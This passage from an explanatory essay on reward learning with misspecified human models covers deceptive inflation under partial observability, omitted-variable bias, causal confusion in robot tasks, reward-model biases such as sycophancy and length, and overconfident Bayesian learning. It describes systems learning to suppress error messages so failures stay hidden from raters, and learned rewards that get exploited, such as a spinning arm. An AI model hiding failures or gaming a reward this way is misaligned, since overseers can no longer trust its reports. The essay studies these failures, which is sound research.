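where G is the true return and the sum runs over everything the rater thinks may have happened. The inferred return measures how good events look to the rater, and training then favours whatever looks best. This differs from the case that Zolnouri and Cayci study, where part of the situation is hidden from the learner. Here the learner may know exactly what happened and go wrong only in assuming that the rater knew it too.

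Averaged over everything a policy might lead to, the two returns are related by

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose the policy that looks best to the rater is not actually the best, and the best policy does not look best. The first policy then looks better than the second but is worse, so its apparent return minus its true return must be larger. This can happen only if the rater overestimates it more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the rater's overestimation rises and the policy looks better as a result, and overjustification when the rater's underestimation falls but so does the true return. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if the same events always produce the same observation. The theorem does not concern intent, and a system can learn to hide its failures simply because hidden failures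 earned better ratings.

The argument also implies a limit on the damage. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this limit as an inequality, in which the true return lost cannot exceed the difference between the rater's errors about the two policies. Raters who are nearly right about every policy can therefore cause only a small loss.

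Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it takes time from more useful work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but instead spends the whole hour proving how much they did.

### How much the rater suspects

Which failure occurs depends on what the rater believes about things they cannot see. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a system has installed drivers for a graphics card, worth 1 unit, and can then install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The rater sees only the log. The system can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more.

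Suppose the installation works half the time. Attempting it openly has an expected return of 3.5, and attempting it with errors suppressed has an expected return of 3. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so a rater who thinks the two are equally likely values that log at −2, which is higher than the −4 for an open failure. Suppressing errors therefore appears to have an expected return of 4.5, more than the 3.5 for the open attempt, and the system learns to do it.

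A more suspicious rater would prevent this. With these numbers, once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83 per cent, the open attempt looks best and the system makes it. But suspicion can also do harm. If the installation works only one time in ten, the system should stop after the drivers and collect its 1 unit. A rater who is 90 per cent sure that a short log conceals a failure values that log at −4.4, while an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. The system then learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the rater would take a log without one as a sign of a hidden failure.

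In another example, the system learns the wrong behaviour however much the rater trusts a silent log. The system has installed the programming language Python and can also install NumPy, a library for numerical work, which leaves no trace in the log when it installs successfully. Success adds 5 units and failure subtracts 1. The system can also produce a long report of a successful installation, which the rater would rather not read. Suppose this report subtracts 1 unit and the installation works half the time. If the rater thinks silence has more than a 30 per cent chance of meaning success, the system learns to skip the installation. Below 30 per cent, it learns to produce the report. Installing the library quietly is the best policy, but it never looks best to the rater, because skipping the installation leaves the same log as a quiet success and runs no risk of a visible failure.

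When Lang and colleagues trained systems on these examples, the behaviour switched where the theory predicted, apart from four settings in the NumPy case. The raters were simulated and the tasks deliberately tiny, so the results confirm the mathematics more than they show how often the problem arises. Lang and Forré cite some evidence from real people. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

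### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

A learner given the rater's beliefs could apply the rating to what the rater thought happened instead of what actually happened. When someone approves of a robot hand because they think it is holding the ball, they have shown that they like grasping. Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four versions of their installation examples. The standard method missed the best policy in all four. A learner given the rater's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

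The remaining failure came from partial identifiability. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system was set to suppress errors, so the rater's comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that gives high reward to success with suppressed errors fits those comparisons as well as the true one does, and even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs would not help the learner tell them apart.

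The method also requires a probability for every possible course of events, which nobody has in mind when they read a log. Lang and Forré propose describing beliefs by features instead. In their example, a rater judges code by four features: whether it contains a security vulnerability, has syntax errors, is simple and is valid. The rater's score is the sum of the features they think are present, each multiplied by how much they care about it.

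For example, suppose the rater gives 3 points for validity and takes off 10 for a vulnerability, but misses the vulnerability in one valid piece of code and scores it 3. A learner that assumes the rater saw the vulnerability will infer that the rater takes off no points for vulnerabilities. If the learner knows the rater missed it, it will infer nothing about vulnerabilities, because a reward function that favours them would fit the score just as well as one that penalises them.

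A second piece of valid code has a vulnerability that the rater does notice, and it scores −7. The learner that correctly models what the rater saw can infer the correct penalty of 10, even though the rater misjudges the first piece. For the learner that assumes perfect raters, the two pieces have identical features but scores of 3 and −7. Its best fit is their average, −2, so it infers a penalty of 5, half the true one.

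Li and colleagues object that methods of this kind need a designer to specify the rater's possible beliefs by hand, and that these specifications do not carry over to open-ended tasks. This is a fair criticism of the 2024 experiments. Lang and Forré try to avoid the problem by proving that the learner's model of the rater need not be exact. It has to be flexible enough to represent any combination of values and ratings that the true model could produce, and the ratings must still be enough to determine one answer. Meeting the first requirement makes the second harder to meet, because a more flexible model usually leaves more answers open.

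For such a model, they suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. One copy would process what happened, and a second copy, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, would process what the rater saw. The learner would fit the reward using the second copy's features, then apply it to the first copy's. An earlier, less capable version of the model might serve as the second copy, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as people. Lang and Forré report no experiments, and they call the imitation of human blind spots the most speculative part of the plan. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the facts internally, so the second copy's features could still reflect the vulnerability that the rater missed. Even with a perfect imitation, the method would need raters who notice each kind of defect at least some of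 the time.

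## When the features are missing or misleading

In the canteen example, the learner had no feature for price, so a discount on dish C distorted its estimates for all three dishes. The same thing happens whenever people care about something the learner doesn't measure. Their choices still depend on it, but the learner attributes those choices to whatever measured feature tends to occur with it.

### Quiet flats

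Suppose a person rates flats only by how quiet they are, with a weight of 2. The learner has data on each flat's rent but not on noise. Quieter flats tend to have higher rents, with a correlation of 0.8 between quiet and rent. If both are scaled to have a variance of 1, a flat whose rent is one unit above average is, on average, 0.8 units quieter, so the person rates it 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points higher. The learner therefore infers that the person likes high rent, with a weight of 1.6, when the true weight is zero.

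Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the ratings are a weighted sum of features and the learner fits a weight to the only feature it has, then

inferred weight = true weight + weight of the missing feature × (covariance of missing and measured ÷ variance of measured)

The bracketed term is the average change in the missing feature per unit of the measured one. A learner with several features divides the missing feature's weight among them according to how much each adds to a prediction of the missing feature. The error can also outweigh a real preference. If this person disliked rent with a weight of −1, the learner would infer −1 + 1.6 = 0.6 and still conclude that they enjoyed paying more.

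After 1,000 ratings, the 95 per cent margin around the estimate of 1.6 is about 0.07. The margin covers chance variation in which flats were rated, but not the error from the missing feature, because another thousand flats from the same town would show much the same link between rent and quiet. The learner also predicts fairly well in that town. Given two random flats, it picks the one the person prefers about 80 per cent of the time (assuming rent and quiet follow a bell curve).

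In a second town, the quiet flats are cheap because they are far from the centre, and the correlation is −0.8. If the learner keeps its weight of 1.6 there, it has the preference backwards and picks the worse of two flats about 80 per cent of the time. If it had started in the second town, it would have inferred a weight of −1.6, meaning that the same person prefers cheap flats. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a linear fit of this kind to measure how strongly a reward function relies on each feature. They point out that the result depends on the data as well as on the reward function.

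### Choices instead of ratings

If a missing feature is uncorrelated with the measured features, omitting it doesn't bias the other weights when they are learned from ratings, because the covariance in the formula is zero. The omission still shrinks those weights when they are learned from choices.

Suppose a person cares about size, with a weight of 1, and quiet, with a weight of 2, and the two are unrelated. In every pair of flats they compare, one flat is larger by one unit. In half of the pairs the larger flat is also quieter by one unit, and in the other half it is noisier by one unit. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the person picks the larger flat 95 per cent of the time when it is quieter (a gap of 1 + 2 = 3) and 27 per cent of the time when it is noisier (a gap of 1 − 2 = −1). Overall they pick it 61 per cent of the time. A learner that sees only size works back from 61 per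 cent to a gap of

ln(0.61 / 0.39) ≈ 0.45

so it infers less than half the true weight. If the person had rated the flats instead, the gaps of 3 and −1 would have averaged to 1, which is correct.

This happens because the Boltzmann formula measures preferences relative to the randomness of the person's choices. The learner has no data on quiet, so when the person sometimes turns down the larger flat for a quieter one, it treats the choice as random and underestimates every weight. This is often harmless. If all the measured weights shrink by about the same factor, the learner still ranks options correctly on the features it has. But the amount of shrinkage depends on how much the missing feature varies. In a building where every flat is equally quiet, the person will pick the larger flat 73 per cent of the time, while the learner still predicts 61 per cent. The learner may also wrongly infer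 that one person cares less about size than another, when the first person cares about more things that the learner doesn't measure.

### A push that the robot cannot interpret

A single action can mislead a learner in the same way, because an action usually changes several things at once. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people, and the push happens to lower the arm. The robot therefore infers that she wants it to work closer to the table, and it lowers the rest of its path.

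The standard learning rule makes this almost unavoidable. The robot plans the path with the lowest cost, where the cost is a weighted sum of features. When someone pushes it, it estimates the path that the push was aiming for and updates its weights by

new weights = old weights − α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. If the pushed path is closer to the table, the cost of being far from the table goes up. The distance from the person's body appears nowhere in the rule, so the push cannot change it. Unless the push leaves every known feature exactly as it was, the robot will learn something from it that the person did not mean.

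A person who pushes a robot arm to correct one feature of its motion usually changes others too. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push an arm once to correct its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of a cup it was holding. When the researchers removed the intended feature from the learner's list of features, the pushes still changed the remaining ones enough to cause substantial unintended learning.

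In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a person repeatedly pushed a robot arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot could reason only about its distance from the table. It interpreted each push as a correction to that distance and ended up moving in an unsteady, oscillating path. In a study with 12 participants, the robot did better on such tasks when it first estimated how well its features could explain each push.

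That check does not always catch the problem. In another experiment from the same work, 12 people guided the arm by hand from a cupboard shelf to a table while it held a cup of coffee, which the researchers told them to keep away from their bodies. The robot had features only for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. From one starting position, some people's routes also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these routes, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people went straight past the laptop, and the robot correctly found that its features did not explain their routes well. The mistaken inference would do little harm as long as the person and the laptop stayed where they were, but if someone moved the laptop to the far side of the room, the robot would have no reason to avoid the person.

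### Features that should not count

A learner can also give weight to features that the person doesn't care about, even when it has all the features that matter. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) tested this with three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

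Each task came with a predefined reward function, which the researchers treated as the true one and used to decide which of two attempts was better. The attempts came from an expert policy mixed with anywhere from 0% to 100% random movement. A small neural network learned a reward function from 52,326 of these comparisons and predicted the outcomes of another 1,770 held out for testing. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward function and another on the true one.

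| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function scored the bad policy above the good one, so poor policy training did not cause the failures. On the reaching task, it gave the bad policy 45 and the good policy 3.4, while their true scores were −43 and −5.6.

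The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, fast joint movement had correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its predictions on attempts like those it had seen. But a policy can make the arm spin much faster than in any of those attempts, and a small weight multiplied by a very large speed produces more reward than the arm could get by reaching. Performance improved dramatically when the researchers removed irrelevant features such as joint speeds, and it got worse as they left more of these features in.

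On the feeding task, removing irrelevant features did not help, because the network had misused a relevant one. Nearly all the training attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of a smaller distance from the mouth. Both rewards favor the same movement until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the robot then kept moving the spoon until it was behind the patient's head.

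Errors in the comparisons made the resulting policies worse, but the test results showed little sign of this. One simulated rater followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 instead of always choosing the better attempt. It mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of the comparisons, but the policies did far worse than with a perfect rater, even though test accuracy was as high or higher. In one case, a learned reward with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5 per cent accuracy that had learned from less data.

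Tien and colleagues also tested a missing feature by removing information about the food from the network's inputs on the feeding task. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the network had that information. The network had put extra weight on the position of the spoon, as the omitted-variable formula would suggest, and on a joint angle and two arm movements that had nothing to do with the task. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without information about the food, so the robot could do the task without it, but the network needed it to learn the correct reward.

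These experiments used simulated raters and small networks, and the failure did not occur on every task. When the task was to make a simulated cheetah run, the network learned a roughly correct reward once it had enough comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the task being simple, since the reward depends almost entirely on one feature, forward speed, that the network could see directly.

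### Long, tidy and agreeable answers

In RLHF for chatbots, the reward function is a neural network, called a reward model, that developers fit to people's comparisons. Nobody writes a feature list for it, but the same errors appear. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that can make an answer look better than it is: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They used a language model to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature.

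The four reward models and three chatbot judges tested disagreed with the majority of people on 39 per cent of the pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the model rewarded features that people slightly disliked.

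The four reward models' training data offer a partial explanation. When only one of two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. A learner could pick up a preference for lists from the first figure, but the second is so close to even that it doesn't seem enough on its own to explain such a strong preference for jargon. Lists are also the least convincing case of an error, since people may simply like them. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15 per cent of the pairs that tested lists.

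It is hard to tell from people's votes whether they prefer an answer for its formatting or its quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines 137,113 votes between chatbots on a French comparison site. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19 per cent higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 54 per cent. The analysis adjusts for other formatting and for which chatbot wrote the answer, but the quality of a single chatbot's answers also varies. If its clearer answers also tend to use more bold, the analysis will attribute some of the effect of clarity to bold.

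Reward models can be biased for or against longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model could hardly tell right from wrong at normal length but strongly preferred the padded answers. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models gave longer mathematics answers lower scores.

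A bias towards agreeing with the user is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the average scores of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. It also finds that public reward models often favour agreement, though how much depends on the subject and on how the user presses the point.

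A controlled experiment suggests that a spurious correlation can lead a reward model to learn the wrong preferences. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes training data in which a phrase agreeing with the user usually accompanied the correct answer. When that link changed, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47 per cent, no better than guessing.

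Fein and colleagues tried to remove these errors by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that distinguished, say, long answers from short ones, and deleting it. This worked reasonably well for length. For agreement with the user, the method could not reduce support for users who were wrong without also reducing support for users who were right, or causing other problems. A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, so a reward model should not simply ignore it.

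Correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a penalty for long answers, its answers became shorter but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The penalty caused this change, since the same training without it left confidence and accuracy where they had started. The researchers then reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such errors. None of the publications reported enough evidence to show that a method had removed an error instead of moving it to another feature or overcorrecting.

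### Would richer features solve the problem?

One reply is that these failures occur because the learner has too few features or the wrong kind. If the learner in the flat example could measure quiet as well as rent, it would correctly infer weights of 2 and 0. A large neural network can form its own features from everything in an answer or a scene, so perhaps a good enough network would eventually find whatever people care about.

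Some evidence suggests that larger reward models side with mistaken users less often. Fein and colleagues tested two reward models from the same family, trained the same way. The one with 0.6 billion parameters sided with mistaken users 43 per cent of the time, and the one with 8 billion did so 24 per cent of the time. But another reward model with 8 billion parameters did so 58 per cent of the time, so size can't be the only factor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also cites a test of twelve language models in which the tendency to agree with the user grew with model capacity.

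A larger network may also fit the training data more closely without getting closer to what people want. Tien and colleagues compared a small and a large network by measuring how far each learned reward was from the true one. The large network's reward was closer on attempts like those used in training (0.210 against 0.233), but farther away on the behaviour the robot adopted when it optimised the learned reward (0.707 against 0.598).

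The scratching task shows that a learner can also fail when it has the information it needs. A proper scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement between contacts and limited force. The network had all the measurements needed to detect one, but it failed even with more data, more capacity, perfect comparisons and no irrelevant features. When the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched, performance rose sharply.

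The result supports the reply only in part, because the right feature did solve the problem but a person had to supply it.

Adding features also gives the learner more possible explanations for the ratings that are hard to tell apart. If ratings are somewhat noisy and the learner measures both rent and quiet, a correlation of 0.8 between the two makes the margin of error on each weight about 1.7 times as wide as it would be with no correlation. At 0.99 the margin is about 7 times as wide, and the learner needs about 50 times as many ratings to get the same precision as with no correlation. If rent and quiet always moved together exactly, the learner couldn't separate their effects with any number of ratings.

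A learner with more expressive features may also be less likely to notice that one is missing. Bobu and colleagues expect that the more a robot's features can express, the more often it will find a plausible but wrong explanation for what someone does, as happened with the laptop. The robot would then need much more varied input to rule out every wrong explanation. They add that any model will eventually fail to represent some human motive.

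The learner needs both the right features and data in which they vary independently, such as quiet flats with low rents. Bharadwaj and colleagues added artificial comparisons of this kind, in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, so most of it remained. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests on real comparisons in which people preferred an answer to one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

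A robot can also ask for the data it lacks. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out which features its teacher neglected and asks the teacher to compare two movements that differ in those features. It also uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant and keeps their weights near zero. In simulation, this method improved on a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. But the method starts from a list of candidate features, so the robot cannot ask about a feature that isn't on it.

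Some researchers instead use fewer features, with names people can read. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on a written rubric. Its training comparisons came from a language model following a document that explicitly discourages flattery, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive. Because the feature had a name, developers could see the error and require the weight to be negative. Leaving a feature out of the rubric also makes it harder for the reward model to learn a prejudice that depends on it, such as gender discrimination. By the omitted-variable formula, though, any remaining feature that correlates with gender can take over some of gender's weight.

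## Why more data makes the wrong answer more certain

At the pond, the learner with the wrong survey concluded that the walker's penalty for falling in is 80 units, when the true figure is 20. Its 95 per cent interval for the penalty would be 80 ± 12 after 100 walks and 80 ± 1.2 after 10,000. The interval excludes the true figure after about ten walks, and nearly every later batch of walks makes the learner more certain that the penalty is not 20.

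The general result behind this goes back to Berk (1966), who studied in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* what happens to a Bayesian learner's posterior, its credences after seeing the data, when its model is wrong. Under certain conditions, nearly all the credence ends up in a set of hypotheses that he called the asymptotic carrier. If one hypothesis fits best, the posterior concentrates on it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describe this hypothesis as the point in the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution.

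### Close in predictions, far off in preferences

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a hypothesis predicts. If P(y) is the real frequency of an observation y, and Q(y) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·ln(P(y) / Q(y))

where the sum runs over every possible observation. The divergence is zero if the predictions match the real frequencies exactly, and positive otherwise.

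At the pond there are only two observations, a detour (88.1 per cent of walks) and a walk along the bank (11.9 per cent). A cost of 80, combined with the learner's assumed 0.05 chance of falling in, predicts exactly these frequencies, so its divergence is zero. The true cost of 20, combined with the same 0.05, predicts detours on only 26.9 per cent of walks. Its divergence is

0.881 × ln(0.881 / 0.269) + 0.119 × ln(0.119 / 0.731) ≈ 0.83

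To see why this number decides what the learner will believe, compare any two hypotheses, 1 and 2. By Bayes' rule, each observation y multiplies the odds of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 by Q₁(y) / Q₂(y). Taking logarithms turns the product of these ratios into a sum. If the observations are independent, the law of large numbers then says that the average term in the sum settles down to its expected value, which works out as the difference between the two divergences. After n observations, therefore,

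odds of 1 against 2 ≈ prior odds × exp(n × [D(P‖Q₂) − D(P‖Q₁)])

and the hypothesis with the smaller divergence wins by a margin that grows exponentially. At the pond, each walk multiplies the odds of 80 against 20 by about 2.3 on average. Ten walks bring them to roughly 4,000 to 1. A learner that started out a million to one in favour of the true cost would change its mind after about 17 walks.

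P and Q are frequencies of behaviour, not reward functions, so the theorem guarantees only that the learner will end up with the reward that best predicts behaviour, given its other assumptions. Statisticians call this best-fitting but wrong reward the pseudo-true parameter. How far it is from the person's preferences depends on the faulty assumptions, and the theorem doesn't limit that distance.

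A perfect fit doesn't protect the learner from wrong conclusions either. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) counts a model as correctly specified if some setting of it reproduces the real distribution of outcomes under every action. This test covers only outcomes, so the pond learner passes as long as it sees only the pond. Its model predicts the walks perfectly, but the learner is wrong about what one of the model's numbers means.

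If the learner also watches the stream, where it has the right probability, it has to find one penalty for water that covers both places, and the fit becomes imperfect. The best penalty is 80 for the pond and 20 for the stream. With equal numbers of walks at each, the best compromise is about 39, which predicts detours on 48 per cent of walks at the pond and 25 per cent at the stream. The real figures are 88 and 5 per cent. Although the walker's dislike of water stays the same, the best-fitting penalty rises to about 60 if nine in ten walks are at the pond and falls to about 25 if nine in ten are at the stream.

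The statistician Buja and his co-authors make the same point about regression, where the slopes of a misspecified model depend on which situations the data cover. So the kind of extra data the learner gets matters a great deal. More walks with the same mix of situations only narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate.

Later work goes beyond the conditions of Berk's theorem. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) notes that his early results assumed independent observations and placed rather strong restrictions on the model. A person's successive actions are seldom independent, and that paper takes up the dependent case. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a version for models with infinitely many parameters, so making a model more flexible does not by itself prevent the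 problem. In the pond example, even the most flexible reward function would still have to absorb the error in the survey.

Learners that are not Bayesian have the same problem. A learner that keeps the reward with the highest likelihood, as developers do when they fit a chatbot's reward model, also tends towards the reward with the smallest divergence. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) credits that result to White in 1982. Updating more cautiously only slows the learner down. According to *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), a rule that raises each Bayesian update to a power, and so underreacts to new evidence, has the same long-run behaviour as Bayes' rule.

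### Where the ± 12 comes from

The learner works out the cost c from the gap g between the detour and the bank, using its own assumption that

g = 0.05 × c − 2

The learner estimates the gap from a series of two-way choices. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, each choice provides p(1 − p) units of information about the gap, where p is the probability that the person takes one of the two options. Each walk therefore provides 0.881 × 0.119 ≈ 0.105 units, and 100 walks provide about 10.5. The standard error of the gap is then 1/√10.5, or about 0.31.

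Dividing the gap by 0.05 to get the cost multiplies the error by 20. The standard error of the cost is therefore about 6.2, and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 12. With 10,000 walks, the learner has a hundred times as much information, so the margin shrinks to a tenth.

Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2012 theorem shows that this is the general pattern. In large samples, the posterior for a smooth model looks like a bell curve centred on the best-fitting estimate, with variance

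1 / (n × V)

where V measures how sharply the divergence rises as one moves away from its minimum. (At the pond, V is 0.05² × 0.105, which gives the same 6.2.) The width thus depends on the amount of data and on how quickly the fit gets worse on either side of 80. The distance from 80 to 20 does not come into it.

The learner treats the survey as exact and the assumed 0.05 as a known constant. Its uncertainty estimate therefore covers only sampling error, which is how far chance variation in the walks could have shifted the result. The mistake in the survey is model error, which the estimate leaves out. If the learner had allowed for the walker believing in any probability from 0.05 to 0.2, it would have found that any cost from 20 to 80 could explain the walks, and ten thousand more walks would not have narrowed that range.

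Statisticians do have a corrected variance for misspecified models, known as the "sandwich". To see what it is for, take an example that Kleijn and van der Vaart give in general form. A learner estimates someone's opinion of a dish from repeated ratings, and assumes that the ratings scatter with a standard deviation of 1 when they really scatter with a standard deviation of 3. Its estimate will be centred correctly, but its nominal 95 per cent interval will contain the best-fitting value only about 49 per cent of the time. If the ratings scattered less than it assumed, the interval would be too wide. The sandwich formula repairs this by replacing 1/(nV) with

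J / (n × V²)

where J measures how much individual observations really pull the estimate about. V is what J would be if the model were right.

At the pond, a cost of 80 reproduces the frequency of the choices perfectly, so the choices are exactly as random as the model predicts. J therefore equals V, and the corrected interval is still 80 ± 12. With 100 walks at the pond and 100 at the stream, the sandwich correction narrows the interval from 39 ± 4 to about 39 ± 3, which makes the learner slightly more confident in a cost that is nearly double the true one.

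The correction gives the right margin of error for the best-fitting value, but that is not the value anyone wanted. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009) argues that the method ignores bias, and that the parameters of a seriously wrong model are likely to be meaningless except perhaps as descriptions of the data. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, add that when the ordinary and corrected standard errors differ noticeably, it takes "considerable optimism" to assume that the misspecification has biased nothing else. A noticeable difference is at least a warning, but the learner at the pond would get no such warning.

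### When several rewards fit equally well

So far, a single cost has fit best. Berk's carrier can contain several hypotheses, and he gave an example in which their credences never converge.

Suppose a canteen regular is indifferent between A and B and picks each half the time. The learner considers only two hypotheses: that the regular picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, or the reverse. Both are equally wrong. These probabilities come from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). Each lunch of A multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 4, and each lunch of B divides them by 4.

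The learner rarely stays near 50 per cent, because the counts of A and B are hardly ever equal and a lead of only four lunches makes the odds 256 to 1. After 100 lunches, there is about a 76 per cent chance that the learner gives one of the hypotheses more than 99 per cent credence. After 10,000 lunches, the chance is about 98 per cent. The learner is then practically certain that an indifferent person has a strong preference, and luck determines which one. If it keeps watching, it may later become just as certain of the opposite preference.

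An exact tie like this requires a gap in the list of hypotheses. A learner that allowed every possible difference in value would correctly infer a difference of zero. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point even when the model is wrong, and finds that exponential models behave well in this respect. The Boltzmann formula is an exponential model when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

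A whole range of rewards can also tie. When both canteen dishes might be worth more than the learner thinks, its credences stay spread over the tied rewards as they were in the prior. But Jin shows that other ties break on their own.

His example is a worker trying to explain a disappointing career with two numbers between 0 and 1, her ability and her circumstances. Two explanations fit the record perfectly. If the cause is her ability, then her ability is zero and her circumstances can have any value, which gives a line on a graph of the two numbers. If the cause is her circumstances, then her ability is positive and her circumstances cancel it exactly, which happens at only one point on the graph.

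After n observations, the worker still finds plausible any hypothesis within a distance of roughly 1/√n of a perfect fit. These hypotheses form a strip around the line, with an area of about 1/√n, and a disc around the point, with an area of about 1/n. The odds that she is simply no good therefore grow in proportion to √n, or about tenfold between 100 observations and 10,000, although no observation ever fits that explanation better than the other. Her prior changes the odds only by a constant factor.

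The same geometry could arise with preferences. A learner that sees someone do nothing about a problem might come to favour the view that they don't care over the view that they have two strong wishes that happen to cancel out. Jin presents the effect as a form of Occam's razor, and preferring the explanation with fewer coincidences is often sensible. But a learner can then grow confident about which of two rewards is right when its data contain no evidence on the question. Jin also finds that an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which explanation the learner favours.

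### Alice, day by day

Confidence in a wrong answer need not grow steadily. In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation of Alice and her nine-day task, the learner that assumed her behaviour was near-optimal was very sure after six days that she did not care about finishing. It lost that confidence when she did the work.

The learner becomes confident because a perfectly rational person would do the task either on the first day or never, since handing it in early is slightly better than handing it in late. Each day Alice waits is therefore evidence that she prefers never to do it. But the learner has to infer how noisy her choices are at the same time as her preferences.

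A much simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the two interact. Suppose the learner considers four kinds of person and starts out thinking each is equally likely.

| | Chance of waiting each day | Credence after six waits | Credence after she works on day nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the task done, rarely slips | 5% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Doesn't want it done, rarely slips | 99.99% | 97% | 2% |
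| Wants it done, acts at random | 50% | 1.5% | 49% |
| Doesn't want it done, acts at random | 50% | 1.5% | 49% |

On the morning of day nine, after eight waits, this learner is 99.6 per cent sure that Alice does not want the task done. Then she does it. Someone who rarely slips and doesn't want the task done would do that about once in 10,000 times, so the learner abandons that explanation and concludes that Alice acts at random. If she acts at random, her choices are equally likely whatever she wants, so all nine days of them contain no information about her preferences. The learner's credence that she doesn't want the task done falls to 51 per cent, almost exactly where it started.

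Observing more tasks would not correct the learner's error. If Alice leaves every task to the last day, each one multiplies the odds of "random" against "doesn't care and rarely slips" by about 20. The probability the learner assigns to her acting at random approaches 1, even though her behaviour is completely regular, and the learner never infers whether she wants her papers written.

Suppose the learner also allows for a fifth kind of person, who wants the task done but has a 95 per cent chance of waiting on each of the first eight days and then a 90 per cent chance of doing it on the last. If the learner gives all five kinds equal credence, its credence in "doesn't care" starts at 40 per cent, reaches only 57 per cent after six waits, and drops below 1 per cent when Alice finishes. This matches the result for Steinhardt and Evans's second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting.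 They note that a longer deadline would increase the difference between their two learners.

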